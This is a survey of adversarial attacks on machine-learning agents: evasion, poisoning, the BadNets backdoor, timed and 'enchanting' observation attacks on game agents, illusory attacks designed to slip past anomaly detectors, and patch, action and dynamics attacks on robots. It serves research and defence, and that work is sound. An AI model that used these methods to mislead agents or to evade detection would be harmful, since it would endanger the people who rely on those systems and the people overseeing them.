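# Attacks on autonomous decision-making and reinforcement learning, and whether they form a class of their own

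## Evasion, poisoning, and how an agent differs from a classifier

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field developed around classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces two main lines of work. Evasion, which alters an input so that a trained model makes a mistake, goes back to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns from, goes back to a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms.

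Machine learning is now used in systems that act, such as programs that drive, play games or carry out tasks on a computer. An attacker can make such a system crash, lose or work for somebody else. It is an open question whether these attacks need their own category or are evasion and poisoning in a new setting. Answering it requires exact definitions of evasion and poisoning.

### Two senses of "adversarial AI"

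The phrase "adversarial AI" can mean attacks on AI systems or attacks that AI systems carry out. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 has one focus area for securing AI systems and another for thwarting attacks that rely on AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a similar distinction for agents in training or under evaluation. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies call an event a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target, and a "control incident" when the AI system is the source. They reserve "control incident" for actions that nobody instructed, and they treat actions resulting from an attacker's planted text or deliberate backdoor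 as instructed. On that reading, an agent that somebody has tampered with counts as the target even when it harms a third party.

This section covers only attacks on AI systems, including attacks carried out by machines. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe attackers who use reinforcement learning to train a strategy for copying a model with fewer queries. The risks in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* include adversarial data, poisoned models, and harmful actions that a model takes without any adversarial input. The last of these does not involve an attack, so this section leaves it out.

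### Evasion

An evasion attack is a search for a small change to an input that raises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

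$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. A common choice of $\Delta$ lets every pixel of an image move by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that a person sees no difference. The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed throughout, because training is over.

Attackers usually use the gradient of the loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, replacing $x$ with $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back into the allowed set after each one. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly.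 That is evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Their defence chooses $\theta$ to minimise, on average, the maximum loss an attacker can cause. Networks they trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a physical stop sign. They wanted the classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45", so they minimised the loss on that label, whereas the formula above maximises the loss on the true one. They averaged over photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. With the resulting handful of black and white stickers, which resembled graffiti, on the sign, the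 classifier output "Speed Limit 45" for every laboratory image and for 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers had built the classifier and had full access to it.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack the attacker chooses training data, and the victim's own training does the rest. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, write this as a problem with two levels. Slightly simplified, it is

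$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the attacker's data after manipulation $\delta$, and $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of clean examples for measuring the damage. The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains in good faith on the combined data and obtains parameters $\theta^{\star}$. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who chooses $\delta$ to make those parameters perform as badly as possible.

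Poisoning is a harder search problem than evasion. To judge each candidate poison, the attacker has to work out what model the victim would learn from it, which in principle takes a full training run. *Wild Patterns* (2017) explains a common shortcut, which is to replace the victim's training problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) still models poisoning as a two-level game between attacker and defender.

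Cinà and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a simple classifier that separates stop signs from speed limit signs by a straight line. The attacker adds training points that rotate the line until ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. This poisoning is indiscriminate because it degrades the model for everyone. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on a few chosen examples while preserving its general accuracy. In 2022 the same researchers thought it unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep neural networks in practice, partly because the methods then available for such networks required control over a large share of the training data.

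A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network. The user will reject the network unless it reaches a required accuracy on test images that the trainer never sees. A dishonest trainer must therefore meet that standard while making the network's output differ from an honestly trained network's whenever the trigger is present. Their US street-sign network responded reliably to triggers that included a yellow Post-it note, and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. After it was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger appeared.

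### What the attacker knows

None of these results means much without its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attacks are usually divided into white-box and black-box according to what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. This is seldom realistic, but it gives defenders a worst case to test against. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

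Keeping a model's details secret gives it only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and use the result against the real target. Most black-box poisoning uses this second method.

### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and affects what it observes next. In reinforcement learning, it learns from experience which actions lead to high reward. The standard model of its task is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. Take a car that approaches a crossing with a stop sign, with numbers invented for the purpose:

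- $S$ is the set of states: approaching, waiting at the line, across, crashed.
- $A$ is the set of actions: brake or drive on.
- $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Braking on the approach always leads to waiting at the line. Driving on without stopping leads across with probability 0.9 and into a crash with probability 0.1. Driving on from the line, where the car can check for traffic, always leads across.
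- $R$ is the reward: −1 for the time lost in braking, +10 for getting across, −100 for a crash.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, shrinks later rewards. Here it is 0.9 per step.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into actions, and in modern systems it is often a neural network. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. A policy that brakes and then drives on has a value on the approach of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A policy that drives straight through has a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Driving straight through returns 10 on nine runs out of ten, which is more than braking can return, but its value is lower because it returns −100 on the tenth.

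The MDP assumes that the agent sees the true state. A real car must infer the state from camera images alone, and an attacker can make that inference wrong. Suppose stickers make the car's vision system label the stop sign as a speed limit. A policy that brakes only for stop signs now drives through, and its expected return drops from 8 to −1. The same wrong label doesn't change the return if it comes after the car is already across, although a classifier's loss counts the two errors equally.

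### What a classifier lacks

A classifier learns from labels that give the right answer for each example, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards that score only the action it took. If a car brakes, it doesn't learn from that run what would have happened if it had driven on. The agent also has no separate record of the right action to check a suspicious reward against, so whoever controls the reward signal determines what the agent learns to treat as success.

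An agent's actions also change its later inputs. A classifier's label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, whereas a car that rolls past a stop line faces a different street. One forced error can therefore lead an agent into situations that it handles badly, even without further attack. Acting over time can also help the defender, as tests on commercial cars show. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four vehicle models from leading US brands. Two of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

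One likely reason is that these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one success. If each moment were independent and the attack worked 90% of the time, hiding a sign through ten moments would succeed about 35% of the time, while a false sign would almost certainly register. The tested systems recognise signs and are not reinforcement learning agents, so the result is evidence about persistence over time, not about learned policies. Still, it suggests that an attack's effect on single frames may not predict its effect on a whole system.

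The third difference is that an agent's policy determines which states it visits, and so which experience it learns from, whereas a classifier usually learns from examples that other people collected. If an attacker makes one road look dangerous early in training, the car may stop taking it and never gather the evidence that would correct the mistake. Some classifiers also retrain on data from their own operation. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which an attacker can poison by imitating faulty sensors, but the detector's output does not normally determine what the plant does next.

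Finally, an agent may share its world with other agents. An MDP includes other drivers in the transition probabilities $P$, as if they were part of the road, and this works as long as they behave the same way whatever the car does. A driver who has studied the car's policy can exploit it by driving legally, without tampering with a sensor or a training file. A classifier's task has no such participant. However, a formal argument that treats a classifier as an agent that takes only one step makes all four differences look smaller.

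### NIST's five sorting dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five dimensions. Any proposed new class can be tested by checking which of these dimensions distinguish it from known attacks. The table applies the dimensions to the two attacks on stop signs.

| Dimension | Main values in NIST's scheme | Stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Post-it backdoor (Gu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
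| System type | Predictive or generative AI | Predictive | Predictive |
| Life-cycle stage | Training or deployment | Deployment | Training, with the trigger at deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise; for generative AI also misuse | Integrity | Integrity |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, test inputs, model or source code; query access; limits on label control | Test inputs | Training process and test inputs |
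| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | White-box | Nearly complete, apart from the user's test images |

An attacker who seeks an availability breakdown wants to deny other users timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the model or its data. Misuse means getting around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a generative model. For generative systems, NIST also adds the capability to control resources, such as web pages and documents, that the model takes in while running.

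A comparison between agents and classifiers depends mostly on the attacker's capabilities. NIST lists six for predictive systems, although one of them, "label limit", is a restriction because the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. The list has no separate entry for control over the reward signal or over how the environment responds to an action. Rewards might count as a kind of training data, but an attacker who changes how the road responds to the brakes is harder to fit into the list.

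## Attacks on what an agent observes

An observation attack changes what an agent perceives but not the true state of the world. It is closer to evasion than any other attack on agents, except that the network outputs an action and the damage is a lower return.

### The first attacks on game-playing agents

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reported the first experiments of this kind. The attacked policies played four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) from screen pixels and were trained with three algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the long-run return of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) adjust the policy directly and give each action a probability.

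Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, an attack from image classification. The method needs a correct label, which an agent's observations don't have, so they assumed that the policy played well and used its top-ranked action as the label. They then changed the pixels to make that action less likely.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the average score by half or more in many cases. Storing the image in ordinary 8-bit form erases a change that small, because neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. Scores fell furthest when the attacker concentrated the same total amount of change in a few pixels. In Pong, one such attack added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others.

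In black-box attacks, perturbations computed on one policy also lowered the scores of policies trained for the same game from other random starting points. For most games, they lowered the scores of policies trained with other algorithms too, though by less. There was some reason to expect these attacks to fail, because each agent gathers its own experience, so two policies for the same game might rely on quite different features of the screen.

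That attacker still needed access to the game to train a substitute policy. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) removes that requirement. Its attacker can alter the frames but never plays the game, and can only eavesdrop on some of the signals passing between agent and game. It trains a network to predict the next frame using the frames alone. If it can also observe rewards, it trains a predictor of future reward, and if it can observe actions, it trains an imitator of the victim. Perturbations that fool these models also significantly reduced the victims' scores. "Black-box" therefore covers more cases for an agent than for a classifier, because an attacker may observe any combination of frames, rewards and actions.

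### Choosing the moment and the destination

Huang and colleagues treated each frame as a separate image and attacked all of them. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that most of this effort is wasted. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far away and loses the point when the ball is about to arrive. An attacker facing an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ ways to choose when to strike. Lin and colleagues replaced that search with a rule of thumb based on

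$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

which is the gap between the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions. A large gap suggests that the choice matters, so the attacker strikes only when $c(s)$ passes a threshold, and then pushes the policy towards its least preferred action. On average over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking every step.

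Their "enchanting" attack steers the victim to a state the attacker chooses. The attacker trains a model that predicts future frames from a sequence of actions, samples 2,000 sequences, and refines its plan using the 400 that end nearest the target. It perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the plan, then observes the resulting state and plans again. In three of the five games, the victim reached targets up to 40 steps away in more than 70% of trials. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made future frames hard to predict. The researchers generated the targets by playing random actions, so the trials show that the attack can control where an agent goes, but not that it can cause a disaster on demand.

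### Why the rate of wrong actions does not measure harm

An agent might face a task of 100 steps in which only one choice matters, and getting it wrong loses 100 points. An attacker who flips the other 99 choices makes the agent wrong 99% of the time without lowering its score, while an attacker who flips only the critical choice makes it wrong 1% of the time and loses it all 100 points. Error rate, the usual measure for classifiers, would make the first attack look 99 times stronger even though it does no harm.

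Error rate tracks harm when errors fall at random. An attacker who flips $k$ steps blindly hits the critical one with probability $k/100$, so the agent loses $k$ points on average. Error rate stops tracking harm once the attacker can tell which step is critical, which Lin and colleagues' rule does roughly.

This example alone doesn't separate agents from classifiers, though. The same problem arises when a program sorts 100 medical scans, only one of which shows a tumour, and weighting each error by the harm it causes would fix the measure. Fixed weights stop working when one choice affects later ones. Suppose a harmless-looking choice at step 10 decides whether the critical step arises. The harm caused by getting step 10 wrong then depends on what the attacker can do afterwards.

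### A formal model of a deceived agent

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proposed the model that much later work uses, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP. For each true state $s$ there is a set $B(s)$ of states that the attacker may show instead, and a map $\nu$ that picks one of them. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the world moves on from $s$. The value of a policy under attack therefore satisfies

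$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')]$$

In the strongest attack, the attacker chooses the $\nu(s)$ in $B(s)$ that minimizes the right-hand side in every state. The model does not cover an opponent who moves pieces or blocks the road, because those actions change $s$ itself.

The car at the stop sign illustrates the minimum. Its policy brakes on the approach and drives on from the line, which has a value of 8. Suppose that an attacker can make "approaching" and "waiting at the line" look like each other, perhaps by falsifying the car's position, and that braking at the line keeps the car there and gives another reward of −1. If the attacker swaps the two states throughout, the car drives straight through the crossing and its value falls to −1. The attacker can lower the value further by leaving the approach unchanged and making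 only the line look like the approach. The car then brakes on the approach, as it should, but keeps braking at the line forever, so its value is $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses small grid worlds to prove that the strongest attack can include a step at which the attacker does nothing. The route to the worst outcome can pass through a state where the victim's own preferred action is the one the attacker wants, so an attack that disturbs every action misses that route. Attacking only at chosen moments does not fully solve the problem, because pushing the victim off its best action may not push it towards the worst outcome.

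The defender is also worse off than in an ordinary MDP, where one deterministic policy is always best from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under attack, a random policy can beat every deterministic one, and an optimal stationary policy, meaning a fixed rule that looks only at the current observation, may not exist.

Both results appear in the car example:

- Under the worst attack, no deterministic rule of this kind is worth more than −1 on the approach.
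- A car that drives on with probability one half, whatever it sees, is worth about 2.7 on the approach and 8.2 at the line. False observations have no effect on it.
- A car that always drives on is worth 10 at the line, the most possible, but −1 on the approach.

Only the rule "always drive on" achieves 10 at the line, and it does badly on the approach, so no stationary rule is best in both states. But a car that remembers having braked can ignore the false reading and drive on, which restores the full 8.

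Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage. The loss in value is at most

$$\alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max |R|$$

where $D_{TV}$ measures how far the attacker can shift the action probabilities. If no allowed change shifts them much, the return cannot fall much. The converse fails, as the 99 harmless flips show. The bound is also loose: at $\gamma = 0.9$ the constant $\alpha$ is 182 times the largest reward. Robustness certificates aim at guarantees that are tight enough to use.

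Defences built for classifiers only partly worked for reinforcement learning agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier researchers trained Pong agents on perturbed frames and raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to 21. Zhang and colleagues instead added a training penalty for whenever a small change in the observation changes the policy's action. This worked much better, and it closely resembles methods for smoothing classifiers.

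### Learning the strongest attack

Finding the strongest attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Because the victim no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the world. The attacker's state is the true state $s$, its action is the false state $\hat s$ that it shows, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The transitions are

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

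This is an ordinary MDP, so an optimal attack exists and any standard algorithm can search for it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained attackers this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). The attacker needs no gradients from the victim's network, but it has to practise against the victim in the victim's environment.

The method works less well when observations are images, because the attacker's "action" is then a whole image. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the attack into two parts. One part learns by reinforcement which way to push the victim's choice of action, and the other uses the victim's gradients to find pixel changes that push it that way. The table gives average scores from the paper's tests, and all attacks in the same row have the same perturbation limit. The first four tasks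 use simulated bodies that walk or run, and the last two are Atari games played by DQN agents. The per-step attack maximises the change in action for the bodies and uses Huang and colleagues' objective for the games.

| Task | No attack | Per-step attack | Learned attack, Zhang and colleagues | Learned attack, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
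| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |

The learned attacks could make the bodies run the wrong way, which earned negative scores, worse than standing still. But attacks that plan ahead do not always do much better than per-step attacks. Against another type of Pong agent, Sun and colleagues' attack brought the score to −13, and an improved per-step attack brought it to −11. A per-step attack can also take later consequences into account by first estimating the long-run value of each action. One such attack cut Ant's score to 268, much of the way from 1,759 to −872.

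Some of the weakness does not come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues in 2021 computed an exactly optimal policy for a small grid world and stored it as a table, with no network. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by a single cell repeatedly led it into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the effect. The result needs careful interpretation because the false position was a real position elsewhere on the grid, and even a perfect classifier would fail if somebody swapped its input for a genuine image of another class. But unlike a classifier looking at a single image, the agent could recover the lost information from its own history.

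In larger tasks, memory alone helped little. The score of an Ant agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, still fell to −513 under the strongest attack. Training the agent against a learned attacker raised the score to 716, and adding the smoothing penalty raised it to 3,765.

### Stealth over a whole sequence

An attack on an image classifier usually stays hidden by changing the image only slightly. An agent sees a sequence of observations, so it can also check whether each one follows from the last. If it pushes a pole to the left and the pole appears to swing right, something is wrong, even if each reading looks normal on its own.

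Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, built this check into the definition of stealth. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution that the victim experiences under attack $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack minimises the victim's return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

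The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence limits how well any statistical test can tell two distributions apart. If it is zero, no test does better than guessing, and the attack is called a "perfect" illusory attack.

Their smallest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Without an attack, the victim sees the true state, acts accordingly and earns 1 on average. An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state and reduces the average return to 0. But the victim then sees the first state with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, and would notice over many episodes. A perfect illusory attacker shows the wrong state every time the true state is the first, and half the time when it is the second. The victim then sees the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would without an attack, and earns 1/6 on average, which is 1/6 more than under the unrestricted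 attack.

In longer tasks, the attacker can show the victim a false starting state and then simulate what would follow from it. Each later observation is the state that the victim's action would have produced from the previous false state. The victim therefore chooses its actions to control the simulated system, while the real system moves through different states.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. The victim's detector, which had a false alarm rate of 3%, caught earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. When an alarm cancelled the attacker's gains, the earlier attacks achieved almost nothing. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the earlier attacks, but they judged illusory attacks to be normal behaviour about as often as they did untouched runs. That sample is too small to show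 that humans cannot tell the difference. The attacker also needed a model of how the environment behaves and the ability to rewrite the victim's readings at every step, which is far more than an attacker can do with a sticker.

### Patches on real and simulated robots

Recent work has moved from games to robots that run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual attack is a patch, a small pattern that the attacker optimises in advance and places where the camera will see it. The patch carries no message, unlike a written command in the robot's view, which exploits the model's ability to read and is a form of agent hijacking.

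*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) introduced patches that raise a robot's failure rate or push it towards chosen movements, including patches that work on a model other than the one used to make them. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) aimed for a single patch that works across time steps, viewpoints and scenes. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) put patches on the robot's own arm and optimised them to maximise the distance between the correct action and the action under attack. That objective measures the size of each error, so a large error at a harmless moment counts as a success, which is the same weakness as in the 100-step example.

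The threat models of 2026 assume a more limited attacker. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the first frames of a task and then fixes one patch for the rest. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and bends the arm's path. In LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks lasting up to 520 steps, an attacker who saw 40 frames made 72% to 90% of episodes fail, depending on the type of task, compared with 53% to 62% for the best earlier patches made from the same frames. These rates include tasks the robot would have failed anyway, which matters most for the longest tasks. The attack also markedly reduced success on physical robots.

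Other attackers choose what the patch should do. *DRIFT* (2026) aims only to make the robot fail, using a sticker 2–3 cm across that covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses natural-looking patches that push the robot towards one chosen action for as long as they are visible, and the attacker can make them using only the robot's outputs. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) lets the attacker pick a victim object by placing the patch beside it. The patch is optimised to disturb the model's internal representation just before the model produces an action, not to cause a specific wrong movement, so the same patch can work on tasks that call for different movements.

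### Is this evasion with a different loss function?

A sceptic can argue that these attacks differ from ordinary evasion only in the loss, because the attacker solves the same maximisation problem with the negative of the return in place of the classifier's loss. Sun and colleagues call their method an evasion attack, and half of it is a standard targeted attack on a network's output.

This correctly describes what the attacker touches, since every attack in this section changes an input at deployment. But the new loss, unlike the old one, cannot be computed from the victim's network alone. An attacker who holds a classifier and a labelled image can compute the loss of any candidate change by running the network once. The return also depends on $P$, the way the world responds, which the victim's network does not store. Knowing how the world responds made a large difference in the Ant results.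 An attacker with the victim's gradients but no knowledge of the world left the victim with 1,759 points, while one that had no gradients but had practised in the environment drove it to −872.

The harm also outlasts the altered input. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this on simulated robots running OpenVLA-OFT, a widely studied VLA model. A patch that stayed in view throughout cut success on long tasks from 91% to 9%, while a patch of random pixels left it at 80%. When the researchers removed the patch after it had affected five batches of actions, or two seconds of movement, only 36.2% of episodes succeeded, even though the robot had a clean view from then on.

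Wu and colleagues tested whether any errors of that size would have done the same. They recorded how far the patch shifted the robot's action at each decision, then gave a second robot errors of equal size in random directions. The second robot recovered in 89.9% of episodes. A third robot, whose errors were the same size but always pointed the same way, recovered in 87.0%. So the size of the action errors does not predict the harm, as the 100-step example illustrated. The experiments do not identify what makes the patch's errors so much worse. They used one type of patch, added digitally to the camera image, and no physical robot.

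The failed robots ran out of time, but no object left the workspace, so the damage was not strictly irreversible. Timing also mattered for defence. Wu and colleagues trained an add-on that helps the robot act correctly with the patch still in view. It rescued 47.4% of the long-task episodes they tested when it was switched on after one batch of actions, compared with 7.7% without it. It rescued 20.5% when it was switched on after five batches.

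## Attacks through the environment and through other agents

An attacker can make an agent fail without falsifying its observations. The attacker can interfere with the agent's actions, change how the environment responds to them, or enter the environment as another participant.

### Altered actions

An action attack comes between an agent's decision and its execution. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) give the example of robots whose control centre sends commands to the motors over a wireless link such as Bluetooth. An attacker who breaks into the link can replace commands before they reach the motors. In their experiments, which assumed full access to the victim's network, they trained a second network to distort the victim's estimates of each action's value. The attack worked in Atari games, a driving simulator and simulated running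 bodies, and larger distortions made it more effective.

Suppose that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and the attacker executes $a'$ instead with probability $\nu(a' \mid s, a)$. The agent then faces the transitions

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} \nu(a' \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a')$$

so an action attack is mathematically a special case of changing how the world works. If nothing limits $\nu$, the agent's policy stops mattering. An attacker who controls the pedals of the car at the stop sign can hold the brake down forever, which gives a value of −10 whatever the car's software decides. Memory rescued that car from a false position reading, but it is no help here.

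A weaker attacker can only remove some of the agent's available actions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this on agents trained by self-play, in which they learn by playing against copies of themselves. Most of the games were small versions of poker. The attacker's advantage over removing actions at random grew with the size of the game, from 2.2 times in a version with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the victims recover. The most damaging removals affected important decisions that came up often in play, much as Lin and colleagues' timed attacks concentrated on moments when a wrong move loses the point.

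### Altered dynamics

A dynamics attack changes the transition probabilities $P$. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of altering a road's surface and redistributing a robot's weight so that movements that used to keep it upright now tip it over.

The standard model of this threat is the robust MDP. It replaces the single $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition functions that the attacker may choose from, and the victim looks for the policy with the best worst case:

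$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

If the attacker can choose separately for every state and action, the best achievable values satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ holds the permitted probabilities for the next state. The agent still sees the true state, and this makes its problem easier than the one posed by false observations. In this version, one fixed deterministic rule is again best from every state.

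A robust policy can give up some reward when there is no attack, as the stop sign example shows. Suppose the crossing is quiet, so that driving straight through causes a crash with probability 0.01 instead of the original 0.1. Driving through is now worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, which beats the 8 from braking first. But suppose an attacker can raise the crash probability to 0.1, perhaps by parking a van that hides the car from crossing traffic. In the worst case driving through is worth −1, so the robust policy brakes. It gives up 0.9 whenever nobody attacks in exchange for a guaranteed value of 8.

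That guarantee covers only the set $\mathcal{P}$. If the attacker can also ice the road, so that half of all braking attempts send the car sliding through the crossing at the higher crash risk, braking is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5. Solving for the worst case is also hard in large problems. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reports that worst-case methods of this kind were practical only in simple environments where the attacker could disturb few quantities.

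Xiao and colleagues searched by trial and error for changes in physics that would make an unchanged policy fail. They first picked a failure, such as a one-legged robot called Hopper turning over, or a car leaving the road and hitting an obstacle. They then looked for a change that would bring the policy to that state at a chosen time step. For Hopper and a running body called HalfCheetah, the attacker could alter masses and inertia, and for the car it could alter friction and the size of bumps in the road. All changes stayed within 10% of the original values. They used two attackers, one that proposed changes at random and one that used reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose as the policy came closer to the target state.

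The learned search reached its target almost exactly only for Hopper, where it ended at a distance of 0.0017, compared with 1.89 for random search. The difference between the two searches was much smaller for HalfCheetah (5.76 against 7.91) and for the car (22.75 against 25.02). These distances do not measure lost return, and a car that misses the intended crash may still crash somewhere else. Xiao and colleagues report that the agents tended to fail under the altered physics. They consider this threat more realistic than false observations or actions, because an attacker can change a road without breaking into any software. However, their search had to run the victim many times under physics that the attacker could adjust.

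One calculation can serve both an observation attack and a dynamics attack. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from the agent's critic, a network that estimates the value $V(x)$ of what the agent sees. They compute the small change that lowers this estimate fastest:

$$\eta = -\varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x V(x) \rVert}$$

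An observation attack changes what the agent sees from $x$ to $x + \eta$ without changing the environment. Schott and colleagues instead move the simulated environment into a state that really looks like $x + \eta$, so the agent correctly perceives a situation that has become worse. They found that policies trained with these disturbances were more robust than policies trained against a learned adversary.

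### Misleading road markings

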